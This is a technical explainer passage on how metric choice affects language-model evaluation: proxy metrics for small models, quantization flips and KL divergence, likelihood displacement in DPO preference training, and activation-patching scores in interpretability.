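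Benchmarks also differ greatly in how early they become useful. ARC Easy gave reliable decisions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target runs used, whereas decisions based on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were barely better than chance at any compute below the target. On the two programming benchmarks, small models almost never produce a working program, so decisions based on accuracy were near chance. Using the probability the models assigned to a correct program instead raised decision accuracy to about 80 per cent.

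The same change did not improve decision accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. But when Magnusson and colleagues also switched the target to the probability of the correct solution, it rose above 80 per cent there as well. The target models may have been too weak at mathematics for their accuracies to form a meaningful ranking, in which case no metric on a smaller model could have predicted the ranking.

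### Bits-per-byte and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a cheap test of whether a benchmark and metric are good enough for such decisions. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models of similar compute,

noise = standard deviation / mean, across the last few checkpoints of one run.

Measuring noise across checkpoints avoids repeated training runs, and in tests this noise closely followed the variation between random seeds. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks. For example, MMLU and the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA had almost the same signal (0.054 and 0.056), but noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA, and the ranking of collections was more stable on MMLU.

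One way to raise the ratio is to replace the usual score with **bits-per-byte**, the loss on the correct answer divided by its length in bytes:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ p(answer) / number of bytes in the answer.

An answer of "the centre of Paris" with a natural log-probability of −4.24 takes 4.24 / 0.693 = 6.12 bits. It is 19 bytes long, so it scores 0.32, and lower is better. The wrong options play no part. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of 25 billion-parameter models, with the following decision accuracies on some of their 30 benchmarks:

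| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 64.7% | 55.0% |

They report an improvement on 90 per cent of the benchmarks. Their detailed figures show 25 gains, two ties and three losses, so the 90 per cent appears to include the ties. Bits-per-byte also reduced forecast error for a 13-billion-parameter model on about three quarters of the benchmarks.

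The formula for decision accuracy in *Signal and Noise* applies the same metric to the small and the large models, so the table's right-hand column seems to show how well small models' bits-per-byte predicts large models' bits-per-byte, not their accuracy. This difference mattered for mathematics in DataDecide, where small models' probability predicted large models' probability but not their accuracy. The evidence is stronger for programming, because in DataDecide the probability of the correct program did predict which large models would write more working programs.

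A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee good decisions. On CommonsenseQA, bits-per-byte raised the ratio from 5.5 to 41.9, yet decision accuracy fell by three points. On BoolQ, the ratio reached 64.8, but decision accuracy was only 62.3 per cent. The ratio measures how consistently a metric separates models, but the differences the metric picks up can have little to do with how the large models rank.

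Before changing the metric, a developer can try averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, which requires only a little more testing. On the 30-benchmark average, with 60-million-parameter models as predictors, averaging five checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy from 69 to 71 per cent with bits-per-byte and from 62 to 77 per cent with the usual scores. Much of the apparent weakness of the usual scores in that test was noise between checkpoints.

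Adding questions to a benchmark helps less than one might expect. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only the top 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5 per cent of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

### Rank, top-k and margin on expert solutions

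All these comparisons involve models with the same design. Models from different developers are harder to rank because they differ in vocabulary, training text and later fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues tried to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They scored each model's predictions of the last 1,000 tokens of solutions written by three stronger models, rather than having it solve the problems itself. They kept solutions that ended in a wrong answer to make the test realistic.

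Besides loss, margin and several forms of rank and top-k accuracy, their ten basic metrics included entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary,

entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) / ln(vocabulary size),

and doesn't depend on which token the expert wrote. They averaged each metric over tokens in eight ways, for example giving more weight to common tokens or to those where the model was uncertain. This made 80 metrics in all.

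To test them, Patel and colleagues repeatedly set two benchmarks aside and chose a metric, or fitted a combination of metrics, using the other four and about 60 per cent of the models. They then ranked all 18 models on the two benchmarks they had set aside. The table gives the rank correlation with the models' real scores:

| Benchmark | Loss on web text | One selected metric | Learned combination |
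|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| USACO (programming) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (two subjects) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| SuperGPQA (hard subset) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The relevance of the text doesn't fully explain the gain. On MMLU-Pro, plain loss on the expert solutions correlated at only 0.27 with the real scores, half the correlation for loss on web text. Fine-tuning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability, which changes the loss but not rank or top-k accuracy, so loss is probably a poor way to compare models with different fine-tuning.

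No single metric worked on every benchmark, even if chosen with all the benchmark results known in advance. The best of the 80 metrics averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.43 on HMMT to 0.81 on SuperGPQA. One reason is that each metric registers a different kind of mistake. Suppose one model ranks the expert's four tokens 1, 1, 1 and 8, and another ranks them all 2. The first model scores higher on top-1 accuracy, 0.75 to 0, but lower on top-5 accuracy, 0.75 to 1. The second model might do better on a benchmark where any slip is penalised, and the first on one where it is enough to make the best choice most of the time.

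The models being compared matter just as much. Patel and colleagues also ranked the 25 DataDecide collections, using models as small as 4 million parameters. The best metric for this ranking was top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens, which reached a decision accuracy above 85 per cent with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. The same metric had a negative weight in the best three-metric combination for the reasoning models. Tiny models differ in how well they have learned common words and punctuation, but strong models have all learned them. A strong model's high average on those tokens is therefore weak evidence of reasoning ability, and subtracting it makes differences on the harder tokens easier to see.

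The single metric they selected most often for the reasoning models was top-1 accuracy with extra weight on rare tokens. They argue that models differ most on rare tokens, such as technical terms. But the weight is 1 minus the token's frequency. If frequency means a token's share of the text, and commas make up 5 per cent of the text, a comma has a weight of 0.95 and a rare term has a weight of almost 1. The weighted metric must then be close to ordinary top-1 accuracy, so its success is weak evidence that rare tokens matter.

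The correlation of 0.81 is impressive but should be read with some caution. With 18 models, the correlation between an unrelated metric and any one benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. The learned combination's 80 weights were also fitted to only about 11 models. Models that do well on four benchmarks tend to do well on two more, so the combination may partly have learned which models are good overall. Average accuracy on the four known benchmarks would have been a useful comparison for the models with known scores, but the paper compares its method only with metrics based on loss. The DataDecide result may also be optimistic, because Patel and colleagues chose the best metric using the same 25 collections.

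The best metric varied again in forecasts of a single model's progress. These forecasts used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million. Forecasts from a metric chosen separately for each of ten benchmarks were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for loss on web text and 5.5 for a curve based on compute alone. Nine of the ten chosen metrics were forms of top-k accuracy, but their values of k and weights differed. A simpler method was more accurate on half of the benchmarks. On ARC Easy, for instance, the forecast from loss on web text was off by 0.1 points and the one from the chosen metric by 4.9.

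### Choosing a proxy and testing it

A continuous metric is most useful when the small models are too weak for accuracy to separate them. It misleads when it rises for a reason that won't improve the large model's accuracy, and the likely reason depends on the task:

| Situation | Metric for the small models | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, models near chance | Probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length | Familiarity with the subject raises wrong answers too |
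| Multiple choice, models well above chance | Accuracy or option-normalised probability, averaged over checkpoints | Gaps smaller than the remaining noise |
| Programs or other long answers | Bits-per-byte of a correct answer | Equally good answers in other words don't count |
| Models from different developers | A combination of metrics on expert solutions | Too many weights for too few models |

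A developer who has finished runs at two sizes can test a metric before relying on it. They rank the candidates by the metric at the smaller size, then check how well that ranking matches the candidates' ranking at the larger size on the score that ultimately matters. If that score is the share of working programs, it isn't enough for the metric to predict the larger models' bits-per-byte.

A handful of old runs is a weak test, however. Five collections make ten pairs, and a random ranking would get at least eight of them right 12 per cent of the time. Trying many metrics makes a lucky result much more likely. With 80 unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one ranks all ten pairs correctly is 49 per cent. Real metrics overlap, so the risk is lower, but it is still safer to choose the metric on some of the old runs and test it on others.

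The test also needs repeating as models grow, because a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio can change with model size. Heineman and colleagues found that SocialIQA's ratio was 8.7 among models comparable to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but fell to 2.0 at 32 billion parameters. For a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion.

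## Comparing a model with an altered copy of itself

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or train it further on pairs of better and worse answers. When they choose among separately trained models, they mainly want to know which is best. With an altered copy, they may also want to know how much its behaviour differs from the original's, and a metric suited to one of these questions can be useless for the other.

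### Same accuracy, different answers

Developers usually tested quantization by checking that benchmark accuracy hadn't dropped. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, also compared the individual answers. They applied six quantization schemes, mostly to Llama 2 and Yi chat models, and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused a negligible number of flips. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43 per cent on MMLU.

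The flips nearly cancel, which is odd because a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Losses should therefore outnumber gains. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's top two options. Compression adds noise to the probabilities, so those two options swap more easily when the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. After one kind of 4-bit compression, 5.0 per cent of its correct answers changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones.

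Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Compression makes 30 of them wrong and changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If those 53 new answers were spread at random over the other three options, 18 would be right and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. But when the original answer is wrong, the right one is often a close second. If half of the 53 change to the right answer, 26 become right and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

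Perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, can hide changes in the same way. Suppose the original assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct token at each of two positions, and the copy assigns 0.2 at the first and 0.8 at the second. The product is 0.16 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 2.5. KL divergences at different positions can't cancel like this because they are never negative.

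Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changed the log-probabilities of Wikipedia text roughly as symmetric noise would. They argue that any amount of such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, which is slightly too strong, because random noise in the logits also raises the logarithm of the softmax denominator on average. The mean loss therefore rises by about the average KL divergence. If the average KL divergence is 0.02, single log-probabilities typically move up or down by about 0.2, but perplexity rises by only 2 per cent.

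Whether flips matter depends on what the model is for. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely resembles the benchmark. For open-ended conversation, they used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 out of 10 and a 4-bit copy scored 7.02, although the copy's MMLU accuracy was within 1 per cent of the original's. But some compressed copies of Llama-2-13B scored higher than their original. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to noise in the judging, and the same noise could explain part of the gap between Llama-2-70B and its copy.

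### How many changes to expect anyway

Even a very mild alteration changes some answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that gets about half of them right. They count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 8-bit | 49.6% to 49.5% | 5.0% |
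| 8-bit to 6-bit | 49.5% to 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 8-bit to 4-bit | 49.5% to 36.8% | 50.6% |

The 6-bit copy is slightly more accurate than the 8-bit one, yet it answers nearly one question in six differently. Khan and T tested whether such disagreements could warn a user that the 8-bit copy was wrong. The best warning score ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 68.4 per cent of the time. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's own option probabilities, which requires no second copy, did so 68.2 per cent of the time. This fits the top-margin explanation, since disagreements mostly reflect uncertainty that is already visible in the 8-bit copy's probabilities.

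Changing the inference software, restarting it or changing the batch size can cause flips even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink before its decisions change, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips in excess of these. A flip rate of 3 per cent after compression means little if a restart alone changes the original model's answers on 2 per cent of items.

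### Distance and direction

Running benchmarks on every compressed copy of a model takes a lot of compute, so people who publish or download these copies often compare them by KL divergence from the original. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) measured KL(original‖copy) on Wikipedia text for 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, and compared it with the copies' scores on tests of programming, mathematics, tool use and other skills.

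Over each full set, copies with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. But most of this correlation came from badly damaged copies. Among the 17 Qwen copies closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00, and among the 16 closest Devstral copies it was −0.24, which was not statistically significant. Perplexity, the share of matching top tokens and eleven other variants were no better at predicting the score.

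The reason is a simple identity. Call an item a gain if only the copy gets it right and a loss if only the original does. The volume is the number of gains plus losses, which is the number of flips, and f is the share of flips that are gains. There are f × volume gains and (1 − f) × volume losses, so on a benchmark of N items

score of copy − score of original = volume × (2f − 1) / N.

With 100 items and 10 flips, f = 0.5 leaves the score unchanged and f = 0.3 lowers it by 4 points. KL divergence tracks the volume well but often gives little information about f:

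| Rank correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen, near-original | Qwen, all | Devstral, near-original | Devstral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.00 | −0.72 | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Volume of flips | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Share that are gains (f) | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.86 |

In badly damaged copies, most flips turn correct answers into wrong ones, so distance from the original is a good guide to quality. In copies close to the original, the direction of flips may be largely chance. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, more flips widen the spread of possible scores without lowering the expected score. The standard deviation is √F / N for F flips on N items, or 1 percentage point for 100 flips on 1,000 items.

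The same reasoning can test whether a copy is really worse than the original. Suppose 10 of 100 items flip, with 7 losses and 3 gains, so the copy's score falls by 4 points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34 per cent of the time, so the drop is weak evidence of damage. If 100 of 1,000 items flip and split 70 to 30, the score also falls by 4 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

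Nikolić and colleagues set the cut-off for "near-original" where the correlation stopped being significant, which guaranteed a weak correlation below it. They therefore repeated the analysis on copies that kept at least 99 per cent of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circularity, but selecting copies with similar scores also weakens any correlation. With 17 copies, a measured correlation of 0.00 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The study therefore supports using KL divergence to discard damaged copies. It gives no good reason to prefer a near-original copy because its KL divergence is slightly lower, but it doesn't prove that the metric has no value among near-original copies.

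All four researchers also have ties to ByteShape, a company that makes compressed models and benefits if buyers stop comparing copies by KL divergence. That interest doesn't affect the identity, which is plain arithmetic. In one test, they paired a ByteShape copy with each of five others on programming problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it only 42 to 49 per cent of the time. Because the ByteShape copy appears in every pairing, this may reflect its strength at programming more than a general failing of KL divergence.

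*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compares two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B, or setting some of its weights to zero. At the same KL divergence, the two methods changed nearly the same number of top tokens on mathematical word problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Reading a reported KL divergence

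Almeida Felicio also worked out how many changed decisions a given KL divergence implies, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. A changed decision here means a different top token, right or wrong. The best guide was total variation,

TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|, summed over the vocabulary,

which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the toy model swapped the logits of "the" and "a", the total variation was 0.56. Averaged over many positions, total variation was close to the share of top tokens that changed. The ratio of changed tokens to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3 per cent of top tokens have changed.

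KL divergence is harder to interpret because it grows with the square of a small change. Noise of size ε in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, but increases KL divergence in proportion to ε². The number of changed tokens is therefore proportional to √KL, so cutting KL divergence to a quarter only halves the number of changed tokens. Some Gemma 3 checkpoints that Google trained to tolerate quantization had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL divergence of ordinary quantized copies, but 0.55 to 0.77 times as many changed tokens.

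The number of top tokens that change also depends on how the KL divergence is spread over the text. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in ten has 0.1 and the rest have 0. Both texts average 0.01, but the average of √KL is 0.10 in the first and 0.03 in the second, so about three times as many top tokens should change in the first. Mathematical solutions are more like the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain, and ordinary prose is more like the first.

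KL divergences from different reports are therefore not safely comparable. Almeida Felicio took pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 per cent. With the same original model and text, KL divergence misordered only 0.2 per cent of the pairs. With different models and texts, it misordered 10.8 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for total variation. The near-one ratio has limits too, as it fell to 0.91 on computer code for one of three new models in a pre-registered test.

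According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard KL function in the machine-learning library PyTorch is least reliable for the copies closest to the original. At low numerical precision, rounding errors can be about as large as the true value, and the calculated divergence for a single token can be negative or infinite. In a test that used KL divergence to decide which layers to protect from compression, one low-precision calculation led to four wrong choices, which raised the resulting model's true divergence by 9.8 per cent. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits in 16-bit or 32-bit floating point (FP16 or FP32) gave results that matched a high-precision reference on every token.

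### A wider gap with a less likely answer

Preference training aims to change the model's behaviour, so distance from the original is no longer simply a cost. The most popular method of this type is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and its loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β [gap − gap₀]), where gap = ln p(y⁺) − ln p(y⁻),

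gap₀ is the same gap before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. Like logit difference, the gap stays the same if both log-probabilities move by the same amount. The training can therefore succeed in very different ways:

| | Before | Both answers fall | Preferred answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −1.5 | −4.5 | −3 |
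| Gap | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability, preferred | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Probability, rejected | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability, everything else | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The loss is the same in the last two columns, but in one of them the probability of the preferred answer has fallen by more than half and the probability of answers that nobody rated has doubled.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

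To see where the probability goes, they used the simplest case they could. The prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answer is one token. They trained each model for 100 steps on a single prompt, repeating this with up to ten prompts. In the table, ␣ marks a space before the word, which makes it a different token:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of preferred token during training | Main gains by step 100 |
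|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

The best-known result is in the second row. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely, by 0.40 on average after five steps, but this didn't last. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and at step 100 nearly all the gains were still on spellings of "no". In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" almost vanished, but other spellings of the same word replaced it. Someone tracking only the exact preferred token would see a collapse in both models, although both would still give the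 preferred answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the spellings would show that the answer hadn't changed.

The size of the drops also depends on how they are measured. The table gives the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. In four of the six rows, the preferred token ended with a higher probability than it started with, so these do not count as displacement under the researchers' before-and-after definition.

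The early rise of "Yes" has a geometric explanation. A token's logit is the dot product of the network's final internal vector with a vector that belongs to the token. Besides changing the token vectors, DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the token vectors have just two coordinates, with No = (2, 1), Never = (3, 0) and Yes = (−2, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 1), and a unit step in that direction changes the three logits by

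- No: (2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1
- Never: (3 × −1) + (0 × 1) = −3
- Yes: (−2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = +3

The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. "No" and "Never" share most of what makes them negative, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that has little to do with saying no.

### When the model stops refusing

Razin and colleagues found evidence of real harm in models' full answers. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, generating two answers to each request and preferring refusals. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so they were similar in meaning, like "No" and "Never". The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. A separate model judged the generated text, so a change of spelling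 can't explain the drop. The training used the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose two answers were least alike in the model's internal vectors prevented the drop at the same learning rate. The similarity of the answers' text poorly predicted which pairs caused displacement. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves a model's general ability to follow instructions, so displacement may often be benign.

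Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and tried to limit it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that preferred answers also became less likely on test data. They attribute this to pairs with similar answers, such as one in a popular dataset where the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female." They multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number below 1, which keeps the preferred answer more likely but narrows the gap between the two. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that process images as well as text, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

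Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several remedies on Pythia-410M. Their own, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected answer once that answer is already very unlikely. IPO and Cal-DPO are older variants that limit how far the gap can grow. The figures are changes in log-probability:

| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
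| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

DPO-Shift and DPO rank best here by the gap but by far the worst by the probability of the preferred answers. IPO and Gate-DPO have identical gaps, but preferred answers became less likely under one and more likely under the other. With plain DPO, the model's most likely output gained 5.85, so the training was concentrating probability on what was already likely.

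These figures are totals over whole answers, so they may look more dramatic than they are. A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes one exact answer about 150,000 times less likely, but if the answer has 100 tokens, each token's probability falls by an average of 11 per cent. A reworded answer might be just as good, but neither the gap nor the preferred answer's log-probability can show whether the model now writes one. To find out, Razin and colleagues had to classify the text their models generated.

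## Finding the components behind a behaviour

Activation patching changes the output of one component during a single run, whereas quantization and preference training alter the whole network at once. The researcher scores each component by how much the prediction changes and treats those with the largest scores as the explanation of the behaviour, so a different metric can lead to a different explanation.

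### Three runs and a score

A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, has two main kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token position separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final sum.

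For the Eiffel Tower prompt, patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records its prediction.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

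The researcher repeats the third run for each component and calculates

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the value of the chosen metric in that run. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

Suppose the toy model gives Paris a logit of 3 and Rome a logit of 1 in the clean run, the reverse in the corrupted run, and 2 for both after a patch. The logits of "the" and "a" are 4 and 2 in all three runs.

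| Metric | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Paris | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.237 | 31% |
| Log-probability of Paris | −3.44 | −2.34 | −1.44 | 55% |
| Logit difference, Paris over Rome | −2 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0 | 74% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The patch moved both cities' logits exactly halfway, but only logit difference gives an effect of 50 per cent. Top-1 accuracy never changes, because "the" is the top prediction in all three runs. Zhang and Nanda normalise only logit difference in this way and report plain differences for probability and KL divergence. On a single prompt, normalising doesn't affect which component ranks as most important, because dividing every effect by the same number keeps their order. Switching metrics can change the order, because a metric enlarges some effects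 more than others.

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ. Suppose component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run stops C. If either A or B is enough for C to work, restoring A alone restores C, and corrupting A alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat patching from the clean run into the corrupted one as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the reverse as a test of what is necessary to maintain it.

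### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested how much such results depend on the method. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with different answers. The model gives the correct token an average probability of 0.49 on these prompts. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, separately at each token position.

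They corrupted the prompts in two ways. One was to replace the subject with another, as in the Colosseum example. The other, which Meng and colleagues had used, was to add strong random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. The table shows the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
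|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise, the last subject token matters more if the metric is probability and less if it is logit difference. With token replacement, it leads on both metrics, but its lead shrinks from more than fourfold on probability to about a fifth on logit difference. The metrics still differed when Zhang and Nanda changed the number of layers they restored together. The choice of metric also affected the results on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

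They don't explain the reversal, but the non-linearity of probability could produce it if the effects are concentrated in fewer patches at one position than at the other. Suppose the answer starts with log-odds of −5. At the last token, one patch raises its logit by 4, while at the middle tokens three patches each raise it by 2. The middle tokens lead in total logit difference, 6 to 4. In probability, the last token leads, because its one patch adds 0.26 and the three smaller ones add a total of 0.12.

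Other choices besides the metric also matter. With either metric, corrupting the input with noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that nearly disappeared when tokens were replaced instead. Restoring several layers together also gave a higher peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.75 in the original noise setting. A finding that "the fact is in layer 16" may therefore depend as much on the type of corruption and the number of layers restored together as on the network.

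Zhang and Nanda prefer token replacement to added noise because such noise never occurs in training and may make the model's components behave abnormally. With noise, logit difference also has no natural wrong answer, since a scrambled subject doesn't imply Rome or any other place. To compare the two methods, they used the wrong answer from the replacement prompt for both.

### A head that lowers the right answer

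Zhang and Nanda's second main test used indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the correct answer by lowering its logit. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.)

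Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched one head at a time, averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if that effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. They detected both harmful heads when they used logit difference or KL divergence, but missed head 11.10 when they used probability.

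The reason is a floor. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the lower threshold at

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

Head 11.10 scored −0.022. It removed roughly three quarters of the remaining probability of "Mary", but detection required removing about nine tenths. With noise, the corrupted run still gave "Mary" a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric then detected both harmful heads.

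When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, which left even less room for a harmful head to lower it. They could find neither harmful head with probability, but could still find both with logit difference. Log-probability should also avoid this problem because it has no lower bound. Patching in the other direction might avoid it too, since "Mary" would start at 0.48 and removing a harmful head would raise it, but they tested only patches from the clean run into the corrupted one.

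A very low starting probability can also inflate effects. To study arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues used a metric that includes the gain in the correct answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as 99, whereas a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as 4. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the measurement with token replacement, they got an extremely sharp peak and traced it to the tiny denominator.

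These failures don't mean that the metrics generally point to different parts of the network. In the indirect-object test with token replacement, all three metrics detected three of the four heads that signal which name to ignore. Two other tasks show a similar overlap. One is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, and the other is to fill in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function:

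| Metric | Later year, GPT-2 Small | Argument name, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 3.0, 3.6 |
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; 10.7 as harmful | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

The results are again for token replacement, and the last column covers only heads acting at the final token. Every head detected with probability also appears under the other two metrics. The detection rule may partly explain the shorter lists, because a metric that magnifies the largest effects also increases the standard deviation, which raises the threshold for all other heads.

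### What logit difference cancels and what it lets through

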